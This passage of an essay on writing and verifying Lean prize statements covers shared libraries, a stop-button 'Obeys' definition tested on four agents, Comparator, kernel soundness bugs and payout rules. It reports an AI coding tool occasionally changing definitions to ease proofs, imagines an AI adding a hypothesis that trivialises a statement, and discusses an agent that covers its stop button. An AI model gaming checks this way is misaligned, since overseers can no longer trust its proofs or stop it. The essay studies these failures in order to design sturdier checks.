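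No error rate is given for the pipeline's drafts, but later attempts to resolve the final statements are a partial test of them. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, resolved five of the 68 over all its attempts, and Bloom's summaries treat all five as answers to the intended questions. It failed on 56 others in 172 attempts. If those 56 had easy loopholes, it would probably have found some. The test can't detect statements that are harder than the original problems.

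### What shared definitions would prevent

The rates above are for subjects that Mathlib covers, and organizers choose problems partly for that coverage. Adamczewski and Bloom considered only problems that they could state with Mathlib's definitions or short additional ones. Problems for the formalization leaderboard on Lean's website should likewise need at most about a page of new setup. The rates show that good libraries don't prevent wrong statements, but they are little evidence of how often authors write wrong statements without a library.

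The evidence from alignment theory is thin, but it suggests that mistakes are much more common there. Li had to define lotteries, preferences and aligned AI systems. As printed, the continuity axiom allows only total indifference, the safety condition excludes nothing, and the deference condition is backwards. If a library had already contained these definitions, anyone applying them to a simple agent would have discovered the problems.

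The main argument for libraries is that each new use of a definition tests it. *Formal Conjectures* tries to get some of this benefit early by asking contributors to prove simple facts about every new definition. Such tests and basic lemmas made up 24% of its statements in May 2026 and now make up 36% of its 7,559 statements. Contributors have also put definitions that Mathlib lacks into a shared folder of 251 files, and they are gradually moving material from it into Mathlib.

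Shared definitions also make results comparable. The three formalizations of MDPs, for example, differ in which policies an "optimal" policy is compared with. Even equivalent definitions cause extra work. The ProofNet benchmark first defined a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, because Mathlib had no definition at the time. A later version uses Mathlib's definition. A mathematician can switch between the two freely on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they agree before a theorem about one applies to the other. Without a shared library, two groups working on the same prize problem could each prove half of it and be unable to combine their work.

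Third, better libraries leave readers less to inspect. Duclaux and colleagues could limit their trusted base to ten definitions because the Foundation library supplied the logic. Readers who had to check a new definition of arithmetic for every prize would soon stop reading carefully.

However, these benefits come from use, and adding a definition to a library does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Parsert and Kaliszyk also wrote most of their own definitions for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and they avoided Li's mistake by proving the converse, which an author can do without a library.

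### Missing definitions or missing concepts?

A 2026 proposal on the funding site Manifund is to formalize existing AI safety mathematics in Lean, including logical induction and work by Vanessa Kosoy. A person would write the definitions and statements, with lemmas to test them, and AI systems would write most of the proofs. But the author admits that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that it has no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. If that is right, a library would not remove the main obstacle, because researchers don't yet know which definitions and conjectures to put in it.

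The objection applies to some parts of the field more than others. Logical inductors, the Solomonoff prior and partially observed MDPs all have precise published definitions. Someone who formalizes one of them has choices to make, but can compare the result with its definition and known theorems. Functional decision theory still lacks such a definition, so if two authors formalized it differently, neither could show that the other had mistranslated it.

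Erdős problems use old concepts that appear in thousands of theorems, and an expert such as Bloom can usually tell which question was meant. Even so, at least 14 of the 100 statements sampled from *Formal Conjectures* were wrong. An author who wants to formalize "this agent is safe" has no comparable body of theorems to check the definition against.

But waiting for the right concept before writing any formal definitions has a drawback too, because trying to formalize an idea can improve it. Problem 978 originally asked whether certain polynomials f of degree k take infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime to the power k − 2 divides them. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. For k = 3, a value would need to have no prime factors, so it would have to be 1 or −1, which a polynomial equals only finitely often. For larger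 k, some prime to the power k − 2 might divide every value. The website now states conditions that rule out both cases. Similarly, in alignment theory, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented their reflection principle and ran into difficulties that were not apparent on paper.

In Problem 978, though, people already knew roughly what they were asking. Formalizing it revealed exceptional cases that the original question should have excluded. If a definition captures the wrong concept, a proof assistant will not detect the error, because the definition can still be consistent and have many useful lemmas.

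A library can even make the wrong concept harder to replace. Suppose the definition of an environment in Lean Machine Learning became the standard one for alignment theory. That definition has no hidden state, so authors could easily write statements about the basement's water sensor but would need a new definition to mention a flood. Most would probably write about the sensor. Each theorem about such environments would then give the next author another reason to keep the definition.

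Developers can revise a library's early choices. Mathlib's developers generalized linear maps to semilinear maps, which let them treat real and complex spaces together. Mathematicians already understood the concept well, and the old linear maps remained a special case. Adding a hidden state to environments could work the same way, because an environment without one is a special case of an environment with one. Making the agent part of its environment would be much harder, because the existing theorems assume the two are separate.

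### When AI systems write the definitions

Proofs and formal statements have become much easier to produce. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized the seven target theorems of two research papers on Erdős problems, using 258 lemmas and theorems and leaving no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. People wrote the first entries in *Formal Conjectures* entirely by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools, and the collection has nearly tripled since May 2026. A similar project could produce a large library for alignment theory within months.

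The same tools can produce wrong definitions just as quickly. The Manifund proposal reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, occasionally changes a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, though this is one person's observation, without details or a count. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* tested AI agents on PutnamBench and guarded against such changes with a prompt that forbade the agents to add axioms, edit other files or change any supporting definition.

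In alignment theory, a small change to a statement could remove all the difficulty of proving it. For example, no computable agent can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts, but such an agent exists for any finite class of programs, as explained in the previous section. An AI system that has to prove that such an agent exists could therefore add the hypothesis that the class is finite. This might look like a harmless technical condition, and the proof would pass every check.

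During a contest, software can compare the submission with the original statement and reject any difference, as the next section explains. That doesn't help if an AI system wrote the original, because the only trusted version to compare it with is then the English one.

It is not always wrong for an AI system to change a statement. Aleph's 28 corrections to PutnamBench changed statements it was supposed to prove, and the company describes them as improvements. A reviewer has to know what a statement was meant to say to tell an improvement from a cheat. The English text of a Putnam problem is short, and its meaning is rarely in dispute. But two careful reviewers might disagree about whether adding a hypothesis to a formal version of "the agent does not manipulate its overseer" changes its meaning.

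AI systems can also test a definition by proving dozens of facts about it that no person would have bothered to prove. These tests are less useful if the same system wrote the definition, because both may rest on the same misunderstanding. For example, a system that takes "safe" to mean "the sensor never reads wet" could define safety that way and then prove that an agent that covers the sensor is safe. Lean would accept the proof and the definition would pass the test, although a person who read the lemma would see the problem at once.

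## How should a prize statement be written and tested?

Before writing the Lean code, a prize-giver should write down what the statement is supposed to mean, in terms that don't depend on the code.

### A prose version beside the formal one

The Manifund proposal to formalize AI safety mathematics includes a file format for writing and testing statements. For each theorem or conjecture, a person writes a short article in ordinary mathematical language. The article gives the definitions and statements, without proofs or intuitions, and notes any differences from the source. A Lean target file follows the article, with test lemmas and with "sorry" in place of most proofs. Separate solution files supply the proofs, and a configuration file lists the theorems for a checking program to compare.

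Comparing the article with the target file line by line catches missing hypotheses and misplaced quantifiers. The article should therefore state what mathematicians usually leave unsaid, such as whether 0 counts as a number of steps, or whether the agent may depend on ε. A second person can also translate the target file back into English without seeing the article. Any difference between the two English versions needs an explanation.

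### Library definitions and fixed versions

The next step is to use library definitions wherever they exist, which mainly catches placeholder values and missing measurability conditions. Rute (2025) argued in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that target files should import nothing outside Mathlib. Joseph Myers replied that more definitions would have to move into Mathlib first. He also pointed out that confidence in a definition's correctness requires fewer lemmas than making the definition convenient for proving significant results. A prize-giver can prove only the lemmas needed for that confidence and leave the rest to the contestants.

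The prize-giver also has to fix the exact version of every library, because a later version might change a definition and with it the question. The investment firm Paradigm does something similar in *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026), a contest to improve a compiler while keeping a Lean theorem about its correctness provable. Paradigm freezes both the theorem and the formal model in which it is expressed, because contestants who could edit the model could change what "correct" means.

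### Four agents and a stop button

Suppose a prize statement needs a definition of an agent that obeys its stop button. A simple version for agents that never randomize might look like this:

```lean
inductive Action where
  | work | cover | halt

/-- Past steps, latest first: the agent's action, and
whether anyone pressed the button after it. -/
abbrev History := List (Action × Bool)

def Pressed (h : History) : Prop :=
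  ∃ s ∈ h, s.2 = true

def Obeys (π : History → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ h, Pressed h → π h = .halt
```

The agent must halt after every history in which someone has pressed the button. The author can test the definition on agents whose status is obvious. For example, an agent that always halts should obey, and the proof takes one line:

```lean
example : Obeys (fun _ => .halt) := fun _ _ => rfl
```

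The table shows how four agents fare under this definition and three faulty versions of it. In the first faulty version, "Pressed" depends only on the latest step. In the second, the arrow in "Obeys" is reversed. In the third, "Pressed" has "for every step" instead of "there is a step".

| Agent | Correct version | Latest step only | Arrow reversed | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always halts | passes | passes | fails | passes |
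| Works until the first press, then halts for good | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Always works | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Halts for one step after a press, then resumes work | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The two simplest agents, which always halt or always work, expose only the reversed arrow. The fourth agent is needed to expose the version that ignores earlier presses. The second agent exposes the last version because the history is empty before the first step. "Every step has a press" is true of an empty history, so the faulty definition requires the agent to halt before anyone has pressed the button.

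A definition can be tested on examples that must satisfy it, to check that it isn't too strict, and on examples that must fail it, to check that it isn't too loose. Li's definition of an aligned AI had both faults, and a test of a few lines would have caught either one. Its deference condition rejected an AI that shares the human ranking, and its safety condition accepted an AI that seeks catastrophes.

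Lemmas about all agents can be more powerful than examples. One natural lemma is that if an agent obeys and someone has pressed the button, the agent also halts after any further step. This is true for the correct definition and false for all three faulty ones. But if the author had written "and" instead of the arrow, no agent would obey, and the lemma would be true for that reason alone. An author therefore needs at least one example that passes, however many lemmas there are.

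The action "cover" prevents anyone from pressing the button. An agent could cover the button at the first step and then work, but still be designed to halt if someone somehow pressed it. This agent satisfies the correct definition. If the author lists it among the agents that must fail, the test will expose a gap in the prose version, which has no rule about interfering with the button.

The Manifund proposal would let a target file leave a definition blank if the other lemmas determine its meaning. This is too risky for a prize. If the author left "Obeys" blank and relied on the four agents to define it, a contestant could define an obedient agent as one identical to the first or the second, which gives the right result for all four.

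### Comparing rival definitions

An author who can think of two reasonable definitions should try to prove them equivalent. For example, a rival to "Obeys" considers only histories that the agent could produce, in which each action is the one the agent would have taken at that point. The proof of equivalence fails for an agent that never covers the button and halts when someone presses it, but would keep working after a history in which it had covered the button. This agent satisfies the rival definition but violates the original.

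The choice of definition may not matter for the prize. We can change any agent that satisfies the rival definition so that it halts after every history that contains a press. The new agent satisfies the original definition and behaves exactly like the old one, since the two differ only after histories that neither can produce. If the rest of the prize statement depends only on what agents actually do, "there is an obedient agent that earns at least 0.9" is true under both definitions or under neither. A statement about every obedient agent may still depend on the definition, because the rival definition admits more agents.

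Publishing such a proof also protects contestants, because someone who has solved the problem under the rival definition can use the proof to convert the solution.

### Paying people to break the statement

An author's tests catch only the mistakes the author thought of. To find others, the prize-giver can open a first round that pays people to expose flaws in the statement, for example with an easy proof, an easy refutation, or an agent that the definitions misclassify. Before that round opens, the prize-giver should run AI provers on both the statement and its negation, since contestants will do the same.

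Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* describes a contest of this kind. The contest tests a Lean model of Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Entrants look for a program that behaves differently in the model and in reality. The organizers' software runs each program both ways and compares the results, so nobody has to trust the entrant's description. An AI agent then finds the cause and repairs the model. The only reward is a point on a leaderboard, which goes to the first person to report a cause. Later entries run against the repaired model, so another program that exploits the same error shows no difference and earns no point.

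The rule about repeated errors can also be applied to a prize statement, because an entry can be checked again after each repair. The automatic comparison cannot, because no real alignment problem can be run alongside the Lean version. A person therefore has to use the prose version to decide whether an entry reveals an error.

The main prize must also not make hiding an error more profitable than reporting it. Suppose the prize is $100,000 and each reported error earns $5,000. If the main prize goes to any proof that Lean accepts, someone who finds an easy proof through an error during the first round can expect to earn more by hiding it, unless the chance that somebody else reports it exceeds 95%. The prize-giver should therefore announce before the first round that a proof which exploits an error will never earn the full amount.

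Each repair can introduce new errors, so the testing round should end only after a fixed period in which no one finds an error. The round will still tend to miss statements that are harder than intended, so entrants should also be able to earn a reward for pointing out that the formal statement is harder than the prose version.

The checking software needs a test too. In 2024 Vadim Fomin set up a system that paid play money for Lean proofs. The first version pasted a proof into a file, ran Lean, and looked for errors and "sorry" (Fomin 2024, *blockchain theorem bounties*). Kim Morrison suggested offering a bounty for False, the statement that is never true, so that people would point out the system's weaknesses. Geoffrey Irving added that whoever proves False can collect every other bounty too. Mario Carneiro recalled that an earlier bounty programme for Coq had closed because people broke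 it too often, and warned that money makes people think first about how to cheat.

### Checking a submission with Comparator

Lean's developers have since built a stricter judge, which the Lean Language Reference recommends for high-reward competitions. Lean's *Comparator* compares a contestant's file with the prize-giver's target file. For the repaired statement from the earlier section, the configuration would be:

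```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["prize_repaired"],
  "permitted_axioms":
    ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator proceeds in five steps:

1. It builds the target file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the computer, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the contestant's file.
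3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. This also rules out "sorry".
5. It sends the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, with the last setting, also to nanoda, an independent kernel.

The third step catches a contestant who leaves the theorem alone but changes the definition of "Pressed" so that it depends only on the latest step. It also catches one who changes Lean's notation so that the same text means something else, because Comparator compares exported definitions, not text.

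The guarantee holds only if the prize-giver trusts the target file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the contestant's file beforehand, because Lean code can run programs during compilation and could alter the target. The sandbox must also work, and at least one of the kernels must be correct.

Comparator also lets a prize-giver leave a definition in the target for the contestant to fill in, but the Lean project warns that many such targets can be gamed. For example, a contestant asked to supply a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis can submit the hypothesis itself. A prize-giver who wants to reward either a proof or a refutation should instead name the claim, such as "PrizeClaim", and publish one target for "PrizeClaim" and another for "¬ PrizeClaim". Putting "¬" in front of the whole claim avoids the mistakes people make when writing out a negation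 by hand.

### Faults in the checkers

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of the designers of the self-replacing robot in HOL4, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Leonardo de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel left out a check for one unusual kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of False. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

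The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, because a false proof needs a different bug in each. Another checker, lean4lean, was not fully independent. It had the official kernel's bug because its developers had ported the relevant part from the official code.

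Lean (2026) confirms that the bug could get past Comparator and advises people who judge untrusted proofs to use the latest nanoda. It also reports that another kernel bug that month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model, did not affect Comparator. A prize-giver therefore has to keep the definitions fixed while updating the kernels. The rules should allow these updates, and the prize-giver should confirm after each one that the statement still means the same thing.

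A different kind of fault affects proofs that run compiled code to save time. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a string function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The company's researchers used the disagreement to derive a contradiction, and with it a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Proofs that trust compiled code depend on an additional axiom, which "#print axioms" shows and the configuration above does not permit.

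Adding more proof checkers does not help when the statement itself is wrong. If the target file's definition of "Pressed" depends only on the latest step, then the agent that resumes work after one step satisfies it, and every correct kernel will accept the proof. Fixing a faulty kernel makes a false proof fail, but if the prize-giver corrects a wrong statement, the contestant still has a valid proof of the statement as originally published.

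### Who gets paid when a proof exploits an error?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows a resolution in either direction to win for P versus NP and Navier–Stokes. For the other problems, a counterexample can win the full prize if it effectively resolves the problem. If the problem survives once someone reformulates it or excludes a special case, the institute may instead pay a small award from other funds, leaving the prize intact.

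The same rule would suit a formal prize, but someone has to decide which case applies. The institute reserves this decision for itself, keeps its deliberations confidential, and does not have to explain itself to contestants. It also waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. According to MathWorld, in September 2026 the institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, without awarding the prize.

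With that much discretion, a formal prize would lose its main advantage, a judge that contestants can run themselves. Fomin chose a blockchain so that contestants could be sure of getting their money. But a purely automatic rule would pay the full prize for a typing error. A compromise is to limit people to one question, whether the proof depends on a difference between the formal statement and the published prose version. The rules could then distinguish four cases:

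- If the proof does not depend on any such difference, the contestant gets the full prize.
- If it does, the contestant gets a fixed smaller amount, the prize-giver repairs the statement, and the prize stays open.
- If the contestant can adapt the proof to the repaired statement within, say, a month, they get the rest of the prize. This covers proofs that would have worked without the error, like Aristotle's solution of Erdős Problem 124.
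- If the proof relies on a fault in a checker, the contestant gets at most a reward for finding the bug.

The hardest case is when the formal and prose versions agree but neither captures what the prize-giver wanted. Suppose a contestant wins with the agent that covers its stop button, which neither version forbids. The prize-giver may feel cheated, but the contestant has solved the problem as published, in both English and Lean. If the prize-giver refused to pay, future contestants would learn that the published problem doesn't bind the prize-giver. I would treat this as the first case and pay in full, which gives the prize-giver a strong reason to list bad agents before the prize opens.

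### Challenges that already use formal statements

Several contests outside alignment theory already use Lean to judge entries. In the second stage of the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, contestants write programs that decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. Every answer needs a Lean proof or a finite counterexample, and contestants can run the official judge on their own computers. In Paradigm's compiler contest, the theorem only determines whether an entry is valid, and the score measures the resources needed to run the compiled programs. Thirteen successive records between 25 and 30 July 2026 reduced that score by 33%.

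The better.codes challenge, which the Ethereum Foundation launched with two partners in August 2026, scores the theorem itself. The foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) explains the background. A SNARK is a short proof that somebody carried out a computation correctly, and soundness of b bits means roughly that a cheater succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. Systems in use aim for 128 bits, but the full guarantee depends on unproved conjectures about a family of error-correcting codes.

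The organizers fixed one theorem about such codes, along with its parameters and the checking software. Contestants prove the theorem with as many bits as they can, up to the target of 128. A program checks that each submission's theorem matches the fixed one, and the Lean kernel checks the proof. The organizers publish accepted proofs so others can build on them. Separate terms govern any payments.

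A score rewards partial progress, which a single yes-or-no statement cannot do. It can also give early warning of a faulty statement, whereas with a yes-or-no prize the first warning may be the winning entry. For example, if a short proof suddenly raised the proven bound to 128 bits, people would check the definitions.

No alignment prize with a formal statement seems to exist yet. The Manifund proposal mentions bounties for formal proofs only as a speculative idea to try if there is time. The project had received no bids. Many questions in alignment theory also lack a natural score.

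One question that can be scored is how large the limit k on proof length must be for two copies of DupocBot to cooperate. Contestants could submit a number K with a proof that the two copies cooperate for every k ≥ K, and the lowest K would lead. The definitions already exist in Lean, and dozens of theorems about other pairs of programs have tested them.

The rules would again have to require the number in digits, to exclude answers such as "the smallest number that works". They should not score the exponent in Duclaux and colleagues' n¹⁶ bound instead, because a contestant could lower the exponent by accepting an enormous constant factor, and the resulting K might be larger than before.
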